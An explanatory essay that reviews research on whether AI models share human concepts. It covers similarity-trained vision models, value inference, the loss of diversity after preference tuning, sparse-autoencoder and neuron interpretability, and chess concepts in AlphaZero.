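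Models can score higher than the human reliability figure because the team scored them against the majority answer. Five people judged each triplet, and the human figure is how often a person agreed with the majority of the other four. Suppose that, on every triplet, each person picks one image with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The majority of five favours the first image 84% of the time, so a model that always picks it scores 84%. A person matches the majority of the other four only 61% of the time (if a coin toss settles ties), because people sometimes give the less popular answer. A model that scores 68% could therefore beat the human figure and still be well below the best possible score.

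The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broadest triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 before AligNet to about 0.5 afterwards. This is probably because the training targets included how people's choices would split, not just the most popular answer.

AligNet improved the students' performance on other tasks too. It raised accuracy in 32 of 40 tests of one-shot classification, in which a model must learn a category from a single labelled photograph. DINOv2's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. A better layout plausibly helps because a model that places lizards among the fruit will generalise badly if its only example of an animal is a lizard. The students also did better when the test photographs showed different varieties of a category from those in training, and their accuracy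 on a set of photographs that often fool models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. However, the student based on SigLIP did slightly worse on corrupted photographs and on drawings and sculptures of objects. Some of the improvement may also come from SigLIP's extensive training and not from the human judgments, because the students were compared with the original models.

### Inferring values from behaviour

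AligNet teaches a model which things people find alike, but a useful assistant must also learn what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this from what they do. It looks for a reward function $R$, a score for each outcome, that would explain an observed sequence of actions $\zeta$:

$$P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R).$$

To calculate $P(\zeta\mid R)$, the observer needs to know how the person thinks the world works. Standard methods assume that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how this assumption can make an observer infer the wrong values.

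In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice thinks of buildings as obstacles and doesn't realise she can walk through this one, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues' solution is to infer Alice's picture of the world, $\tilde T$, together with her preferences:

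$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose Alice chooses between a bakery and a restaurant in three neighbourhoods. In the first, she can reach the bakery by ordinary streets, and she goes there. In the other two, she could reach it only by cutting through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks both places are accessible, and otherwise goes to the only one she thinks she can reach. If she knows the buildings are unlocked, her three choices have a probability of $0.9\times0.1\times0.1=0.009$ if she prefers the bakery and $0.1\times0.9\times0.9=0.081$ if she prefers the restaurant. The standard method assumes that she knows, so it favours the restaurant by nine to one. If she doesn't know, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, because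 only her first choice reveals a preference. If all four combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers the bakery is $0.909/1.09$, or about 83%.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people moving through small mazes with similar shortcuts. Both methods inferred the right preference when the person used the shortcuts. When the person ignored them and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the joint method still inferred the right preference, but the standard method confidently inferred the wrong one.

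They also give a bound on how much worse a policy based on the wrong picture could perform. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1,$$

where $T$ gives the true probabilities of what follows each action $a$ in each situation $s$, $\tilde T$ gives the probabilities the person assumes, and $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) says how much later rewards count. The bound grows quickly as later rewards count for more, but it says little about Alice. For someone who takes an open door for a wall, the difference between $T$ and $\tilde T$ has its maximum value of 2, and whenever $\gamma$ is above one half the bound exceeds the largest loss that is possible at all. The simulations are the better evidence here.

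Rane and colleagues showed 100 people the same routes and asked whether the traveller had noticed the shortcuts and which goal the traveller preferred. In the hard case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with at least 98% in the other three cases. The instructions had explained that travellers might overlook the shortcuts and that a goal could therefore seem inaccessible. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason with this possibility once they know of it, but not that they would think of it unprompted. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation rests on only four cases.

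Alice arguably lacks a fact about one building rather than a concept. The argument still applies to concepts, because someone who doesn't distinguish two kinds of thing can't act on the difference. A harder problem is that the joint method needs a list of the ways a person might see the world. For the mazes, that list had two entries, but a real street has countless features that someone might ignore.

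### Whether human-like concepts make values easier to learn

If Rane and colleagues are right, a model that shares people's concepts should learn their values more easily. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay for a taxi ride or no longer bringing wine to a friend who is a recovering alcoholic. One group of people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and another rated how similar the actions were.

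A simple learning program then repeatedly chose from ten of these actions and received the human rating, with a little noise, as its reward. Its representation was fixed. It used a table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of 20 language models, and predicted the rating of a new action from those of similar ones:

$$\hat y=K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y.$$

Here $y$ lists the ratings received so far, $K$ holds the similarities among the rated actions, and $K_*$ holds the similarities between those actions and the new one. If the program gets a low rating for stealing sweets, human-like similarities will lead it to expect a low rating for stealing a coin, but similarities based on wording might lead it to avoid buying sweets. In simplified cases, Wynn and colleagues show that errors in $K_*$ do more damage than errors of the same size in $K$.

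The program learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Its choices among these new actions tended to have higher average moral ratings when its similarities matched human ones more closely (a correlation of 0.63). Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other properties, including honesty, fairness and popularity. The correlation was positive for all except difficulty, where it was −0.24, perhaps because an action's difficulty depends on who is doing it.

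The benefit was less clear while the program was still learning. More human-like similarities correlated with higher average moral ratings (0.36) but also weakly with more actions rated below 50 (0.14). Wynn and colleagues found that most of the extra bad actions were rated just below the cutoff, and that the program took far fewer very bad ones.

The 20 language models differ in many ways, so these correlations alone don't show that human-like similarities caused the improvement. Wynn and colleagues found much stronger evidence by gradually shifting each model's similarities towards the human ones, which improved the program's results for every model. The human similarities may have an unfair advantage, though. People may rate theft and an unpaid taxi fare as similar partly because both are wrong, so the ratings may already contain some of the moral judgment that the program had to learn.

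It is also unclear how much this matters for modern assistants. When nine chat models played the same game in words, most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, and the correlation with moral rating fell to 0.10. Their earlier training had already taught them most of what the game tests. The program's similarities never changed, so the study shows that human-like concepts help a system learn values but did not test whether learning values makes its concepts more human.

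### Less variety after preference tuning

Preference tuning might also affect how models represent differences between people's concepts. Murthy and colleagues simulated populations using five pairs of language models, all with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had been preference-tuned, and the other hadn't, or in one case had less of this tuning. To simulate different individuals with one model, the team either made its word choices more random or put different text before the question. Some of this text described a person's age, race, home town and job, and some was irrelevant or scrambled.

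In the first test, each simulated individual named the colour it associated with a word, twice for each of 199 words. If people's associations really differ, one person's two answers should be closer to each other than to a stranger's. One person might link "Tuesday" with blue both times, for example, and another with yellow both times. For each word $w$, Murthy and colleagues measured diversity as

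$$d_w=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{\lvert\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\rvert}{\sqrt2},$$

where $S$ is the set of individuals, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$ is the perceived difference between an individual's two colours, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the average difference between the colours of different individuals. People scored 15.8 and every model scored lower. Preference tuning lowered the score by a further 0.5 on average, a small but statistically reliable change. The Gemma models were an exception when the team varied randomness.

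This measure can confuse random answers with differences between people. Suppose half of a population always answers red and half always answers blue. Each person's two answers are identical, and the average difference between people is half the distance from red to blue. If everyone instead answers red or blue at random each time, a person's two answers are either identical or the full red-to-blue distance apart, and in both cases each answer is half that distance from the population average. The formula gives the two populations the same score, although only the first contains people with different associations. A lower score after tuning could therefore mean that the model's answers became less random rather than that its simulated people became more alike.

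The second test deals with this better. It uses Marti and colleagues' questions and clustering method to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one version of a concept. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models fell well short, though a few without preference tuning reached the human level in some conditions. Preference tuning lowered the probability by about 0.08 on average. The simulated individuals often disagreed with one another at least as much as people do, but their disagreements rarely sorted them into consistent groups. The models also mostly did not show more variety for politicians than for animals.

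The evidence doesn't fully support the usual summary of this result, that human feedback makes models' concepts less diverse. In four of the five pairs, an AI system supplied the preferences. The fifth pair used human preferences, but its untuned model gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both tests. Some pairs also differed in more than preference tuning. The evidence suggests that tuning towards one set of preferences reduces diversity, but it doesn't show whether human judges would have the same effect as AI ones.

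### What one-sided training removes

A model that gives everyone the same answer might still be able to give a different one on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examined whether further training also removes this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side and tested them repeatedly during training. Because they trained a separate copy towards each side of six such contrasts, the original model's leanings can't explain the results.

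When trained on example answers, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, as intended, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. But they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. Two forms of preference tuning had similar effects, which grew stronger with more training or when the researchers let the model move further from its starting point.

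Dierking and colleagues then gave the models the simpler task of picking which of two answers expresses a given view. The models lost this ability at about the same rate. Only a small share of the failures came from models refusing to follow the instruction when they could identify the right answer. This is direct evidence that training on behaviour can damage a model's use of a concept, since someone who understands collectivism can recognise a collectivist answer without agreeing with it.

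The concept doesn't seem to disappear completely. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama models on the recognition question alone, both recognition and the ability to take the other side rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their favoured default. This quick recovery suggests that the models had kept much of the underlying knowledge. It doesn't prove that losing recognition caused them to lose the ability to take the other side, because the prompts for the two tasks had similar wording. The training was also deliberately more one-sided than a commercial assistant's, so the results show that the effect can occur, but not how large it usually is.

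### Closer to the average, further from individuals

Preference tuning can thus reduce variety, but Studdiford and colleagues found that agreement with people rose slightly after preference tuning and more after instruction tuning. Agreement can rise while variety falls because the human layout in that survey combined the choices of thousands of people. A model can move towards the centre of a population while representing less of the variation around it.

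The odd-one-out score is higher for a model that always gives the majority answer than for one that reproduces the spread of human answers. If 70% of people pick the starfish and 30% pick the cat, a model that always picks the starfish scores 70%. A model that reproduces the split represents the population better, but it agrees with a random person only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time.

AligNet avoids part of this problem because it trains on the full distribution of answers, not just the most popular one. But it gives each image the same position for all users. It can represent that 30% of people would pick the cat, but not that a particular user nearly always groups things by colour. The THINGS data suggest that such stable differences between people are common.

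Preference tuning can go further and almost eliminate the minority answer. Dierking and colleagues use a standard result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best solution gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,r(x,y)\big),$$

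where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that the original model gives both equally often. Under the usual method of turning such choices into rewards, the difference in reward is $\log(55/45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the tuned model gives answer A 55% of the time, just as the raters would. With $\beta=10$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta=20$, 98%. A slight majority among the raters has become near-unanimity in the model.

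This outcome depends on the objective, so developers can change it. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the mix of views in a model's answers close to a chosen target. If ordinary tuning would make the model express view $v$ with probability $p(v)$ and the target is $q(v)$, tuning with the penalty makes that probability proportional to $p(v)^{1-\alpha}q(v)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty. The relative frequency of different answers that express the same view doesn't change. In the example with $\beta=20$, a target of 55% and $\alpha=0.9$ would lower the probability of answer A from 98% to about 64%. In two preliminary experiments with a version of Llama 3, a practical form of this method moved the mix of views on one cultural contrast closer to its target, while the model still learned to favour one side of another contrast.

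Someone has to choose the target, and a model that gives the right mix of answers across a population will still give many users an answer that doesn't fit their own concepts. To serve a particular person, a model has to work out which concepts that person is using and then apply them. Alice's observer failed to work out which concepts were in use, and the one-sided training made models worse at applying them.

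## Tracking internal features while a model trains

In the experiments on one-sided training, models lost the ability to recognise an opposing view but regained it after brief practice, so the underlying concept had probably survived. Researchers can check this kind of inference by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and comparing how each one internally represents the same text. They then need a way to find the same feature in every checkpoint and work out what it responds to.

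### How a sparse autoencoder works

For several years, most researchers thought that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would make single neurons a poor place to look for features. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to recover those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

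Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives the basic equations. For a vector $x$ from the model, the autoencoder computes a list of activations $c$, one per feature, and then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat x=M^{\top}c.$$

Each row of $M$ is the direction of one feature, $b$ sets how strongly a feature must be present before it counts, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise

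$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert c\rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the vector and the second is a charge proportional to the total activation.

The penalty on activations makes the result sparse. Suppose the model's vector is $(3,4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The first two can rebuild the vector exactly with activations of 3 and 4, and the third can do so alone with an activation of 5. Training favours the third direction because its total activation is 5 instead of 7. If the model produces vectors like $(3,4)$ whenever a text is about cats, the dictionary will tend to gain a direction for cats. But the objective measures only reconstruction error and total activation, so the directions it produces may not correspond to human concepts.

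Real dictionaries are far larger. Chopra's biggest has 262,144 features for vectors of 1,152 numbers. Another common version of the autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero.

To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. A language model now often does this and writes a short description. Chopra took ready-made descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online service, and had another language model sort them into categories such as "code" and "safety".

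A good description should predict when the feature will be active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this for single neurons by giving each description to a judge model. The judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the label "animals" would pass for a neuron that responds only to cats. In a harder test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation word by word, and these estimates recovered 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

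### Concepts that form early in pretraining

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tracked human-like concepts through pretraining without an autoencoder. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, in which every model saw the same text in the same order. For each concept, such as "cat", they collected 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things. They then ranked the sentences by how strongly each neuron responded and calculated the neuron's average precision,

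$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i},$$

where $P$ is the number of sentences about the concept and $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$th of them. A neuron that ranks all the cat sentences first scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.29. Neurons above 0.5 counted as "expert neurons" for the concept.

If $A$ and $B$ are the expert neurons for two concepts, their overlap is

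$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared these overlaps with human similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. At the end of training, the correlation was 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for the one with 1 billion and 0.79 for the one with 12 billion. The correlation between different people's ratings was 0.84. The pattern began to appear around step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3% of the way through training.

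The neurons also reflected broader categories. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were experts on all of dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs were also experts on "animal". When Fedzechkina and colleagues instead paired category names with members of randomly chosen categories, such as "animal" with items of clothing, the figure for "animal" was 8%. With the correct pairings, the figures for the ten categories ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports.

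The neurons involved took longer to settle. Before step 36,000, the expert neurons for a concept at one checkpoint overlapped little with those at the next. The relations between concepts may therefore become human-like while the neurons that represent the concepts are still changing, which is another reason not to compare networks neuron by neuron.

Some of the agreement may come from the test sentences, which were written by another language model, Mistral 7B. A story about a cat may well mention a dog, so the same neurons could respond to both the cat and dog sentences because they share words. This can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation was not significant at the first checkpoint, when the network had learned almost nothing. But a network that had learned only which words tend to occur together might do well. The comparison with word vectors, whose correlation with people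 never exceeded 0.25, is also uneven, because each word vector came from one word and the expert neurons came from hundreds of sentences. Fedzechkina and colleagues accept that the task may be too easy to separate the models. They also didn't activate the neurons to see what the model would write, so they didn't test whether the model uses these concepts as people do.

Researchers at Brown University studied a less concrete distinction in work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They found directions inside language models that separate improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. For example, washing a car with champagne is improbable, washing it with moonlight is impossible, and washing it with Thursday is nonsensical. The models' representations also tracked human uncertainty about which category an event belongs to, so the match with human judgment extends to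 borderline cases. This suggests that a single direction can hold graded information that the overall distance between two vectors obscures, which may partly explain why Shani and colleagues found so little trace of typicality in such distances.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Later training starts from a model that already has most of these concepts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. They fitted one dictionary of 12,288 features to vectors from all the checkpoints together and kept it fixed. A separate autoencoder for each checkpoint would have numbered its features arbitrarily, so feature 50 in one wouldn't correspond to feature 50 in the next.

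The overlap $J$, defined above, between the active features and those of the original model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. Du and colleagues describe this as a turnover of about 28%, which overstates the change, because two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.716 share about 83% of their members. Some of the replacements may also be trivial. The autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a tiny change can swap the 32nd with the 33rd.

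Features' average activations changed most near the output of the 28-layer model. The largest shift for any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that became more active responded mostly to arithmetic signs, the marks around formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. The features that became less active responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting phrases.

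The reward explains much of this. The model was rewarded only for correct answers in a required format. It used that format in 9% of its answers before training and 53% after. The share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5% to 17.5%, but the share correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 31%. Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's vectors, without any training. This raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers to 19%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. So these 600 steps mostly taught the model to use the required format for answers it could already work out. In a longer run of 2,000 steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30% to 41%, which is harder to attribute to formatting.

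The measurements may exaggerate the role of formatting. Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer, where one would expect to find information about how to start an answer. The dictionary also did not account for about half of the variation in the vectors, so the measurements would miss changes in that half.

### What supervised fine-tuning changes

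In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. Instruction tuning is one kind. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared it with reinforcement learning by training two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, one with each method. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the vectors of two models from one shared list of activations. Each feature has a separate direction for each model, and the lengths of the two directions show where the feature is used:

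$$r_k=\frac{\lVert w_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert w_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}.$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share feature $k$. A value near 1 means only the tuned model has it, and a value near 0 means only the base model has it.

Most features were close to 0.5 under both methods. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features above 0.8, most of which appeared early and stayed. It left a fair number of the base model's features unused. Reinforcement learning produced few new features, and the most distinctive of them kept changing until late in training. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast. The models' behaviour is consistent with these results. On a test of common sense, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning on mathematics and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

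The two methods differed in more than the objective, though. The supervised model imitated full solutions written by a teacher model, while the other was graded only on its final answer. The supervised model's new features may come from the teacher's way of writing. The crosscoder could also exaggerate how new these features are. Its sparsity penalty grows with the length of a feature's direction in each model, so a feature that is weak in the base model can shrink to nothing there and seem unique to the tuned model.

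Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and examined them with dictionaries that Google had fitted to the original model. After training on logical inference, the average cosine similarity at layer 22 was still 0.960 between the old and new vectors, but only 0.557 between the old and new lists of feature activations. Chopra concludes that the stability of the vectors hides a substantial change in meaning.

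The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a cosine similarity of 0.960 doesn't indicate much stability. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 28% of their length, which could easily move many features across the threshold at which they count as active. Some of those changes, though perhaps not all, will affect the model's behaviour.

In Chopra's results, training a model to refuse harmful requests changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The similarity of the feature activations fell to 0.71 at layer 22 and 0.90 at layer 7. Chopra argues that refusal training affects earlier layers than other training does, since it disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But these counts differ because the method keeps the ten most disrupted features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, and it flagged three directions at layer 7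 and one at layer 22.

### Less human-like, or only more or less active?

None of these three studies compared features with human judgments, so none shows that later training makes a model's concepts less human-like. Du and colleagues measured how active features were, as did Chopra. With a fixed dictionary, a feature's direction can't change, so researchers can observe only changes in how often or how strongly the feature is active.

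A change in a feature's activity can mean that the model's concept has changed, even if the feature's direction and label have not. For example, if a "bird" feature stops responding to penguins but still responds to robins, the model's category has changed. Averaged over many inputs, the feature would only appear slightly less active. Researchers could look for such changes by repeating the expert-neuron comparison on checkpoints from after pretraining. The similarity scores that Studdiford and colleagues reported for each stage of training don't show whether these changes occur, because the scores depend on the models' answers.

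The limited evidence suggests that later training mostly adjusts how a model uses existing features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the same neurons in several models before and after fine-tuning, and report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They also found that most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it. Supervised fine-tuning may also create some new features, if those that Shi and colleagues found are real.

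An autoencoder dictionary fitted to the old model has no feature for a concept that the model acquires later. Suppose that fine-tuning gives the model a new direction for robot dogs, and that this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the old "dog" feature and little in common with any other. The autoencoder will represent a robot dog as a moderately active dog feature and leave about 64% of the vector's squared length in the reconstruction error. Because researchers don't label that error, they would mistake the new concept for a small increase in the model's use of its old dog concept.

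A dictionary fitted to old and new checkpoints together can include new directions, and a crosscoder can also show which checkpoint uses them. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning creates new features, but report no results from it.

### Whether single neurons are readable

The belief that neurons mix unrelated concepts, which led researchers to use autoencoders, is now disputed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". It estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

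In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Comparing results for the same model is somewhat fairer. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, and that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. However, the tools and the criterion also changed between those two results.

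Cammarata proposes that neurons extend from one concept to related ones as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), publishing with Anthropic, reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining how neurons affect the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't show whether a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to mix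 unrelated concepts if judged by the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect on the output in both contexts.

The dispute is partly about what counts as one job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, found that most neurons have one dominant use but some have several unrelated ones.

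A model could remain hard to understand even if each of its neurons had a clear description, because a concept might depend on thousands of neurons together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

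A readable neuron also needn't match a concept that people use. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to the feeling of vindication when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Most people would understand this feeling at once, though few would have thought of it as a category.

### When a label is too familiar

Labels can make a feature seem closer to a human concept than it is, because annotators have only human words to describe it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers thought meant "God" could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Naming a feature after its strongest activations can lead to this mistake. For example, a feature might be active on 1,000 passages, of which the 20 that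 activate it most strongly all mention God and 600 of the rest describe mountains and sunsets. An annotator who reads only the top 20 would call it "God", although the label fits at most 40% of the passages.

A fixed list of categories adds to the problem. Chopra drew up seven categories after reading descriptions of the features, and the language model had to put every feature into one of them. After training on logical inference, it classed 40% of the disrupted features at layer 22 as "code", although the task involves no programming. Chopra suggests that fine-tuning repurposes code features as a general scaffold. But that 40% is four features out of ten, and they may never have been specifically about code. A feature that responds to short, rigidly formatted text would also be active on programs, and a language model might well describe it as a code feature.

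A poor label can also make a feature look stranger than it is. One neuron in an early image model became a famous example of mixed concepts because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. This is also a human label, found by searching for something cats and cars have in common, so it could be another case of seeing a familiar pattern. But it has support from predictions that could have failed. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

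Testing a feature on borderline cases is more informative than testing it on random text. For a supposed "bird" feature, researchers could try a penguin, a bat and an aeroplane, and compare the feature's responses with people's judgments of the same items. This would show how closely the feature matches the human concept and where their boundaries differ. The method works less well for a feature that corresponds to no human concept, because researchers need a rough idea of what a feature detects before they can choose borderline cases.

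## Concepts learned without human data, and concepts people lack

The best place to look for features that match no human concept is a system that never learned from people. Such a system also helps to test whether models share human concepts because they learn about the same world or because they learn from human data. If it develops human concepts, human examples can't be the reason.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess better than any person, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. The network starts with random weights, so AlphaZero plays badly at first. Training adjusts the weights to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games. AlphaZero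 then uses the improved network to play the next games.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network at many points during a million training steps. They defined a concept as a function that gives each position a number. Some of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team wrote 116 more, for features such as pins and forks.

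For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. If $z_n$ is the layer's vector for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the value of the concept there, the probe for a concept with continuous values minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to assemble a concept the network hasn't computed. Only the probes were trained on the positions from human games. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw board and to the untrained network. Those probes did badly on many concepts, so training must have made these concepts easier to read from the network.

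The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that by step 64,000 a probe at the tenth of 20 layers could predict more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way. The main changes came early:

| Training step | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space begin to predict its evaluations |
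| 25,000–60,000 | It adopts standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Many human concepts start to become readable, and king safety, threats and mobility begin to matter much more to its evaluations |
| 128,000 | The values it places on pieces are close to the conventional ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He judged that the network learned in a similar order, with the value of material first and king safety later.

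The result for Stockfish's overall score is the least surprising, since that score estimates who is winning and AlphaZero is trained to predict the winner. Probes could also accurately detect whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which is more telling because the training objective doesn't include such threats.

A probe shows that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues came closer to testing use by predicting the network's evaluation from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. The resulting weights approached the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or a bishop about three. This suggests that material plays a somewhat similar role in the network's evaluations and in people's, but the evidence is correlational, and the network could be using something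 else that tends to accompany material.

The match is also incomplete. Probes failed on several concepts, mostly to do with pawns, although the penalty on weights may be part of the reason. The network's match with Stockfish on threats improved during training, then worsened as AlphaZero grew stronger. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did in 12, and White could take Black's queen in all of them. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to account for moves slightly ahead.

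AlphaZero's choice of moves differed between training runs despite shared concepts. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two more runs strongly favored the other reply.

### A world that people made

These results count against the idea that a network needs human examples to acquire human concepts, and they fit the natural abstraction hypothesis. But people invented the pieces and the goal of chess, and they may have kept the rules that led to games they could think about. AlphaZero's designers also gave the network a separate grid for each type of piece, so it never had to learn that knights are a distinct type of piece.

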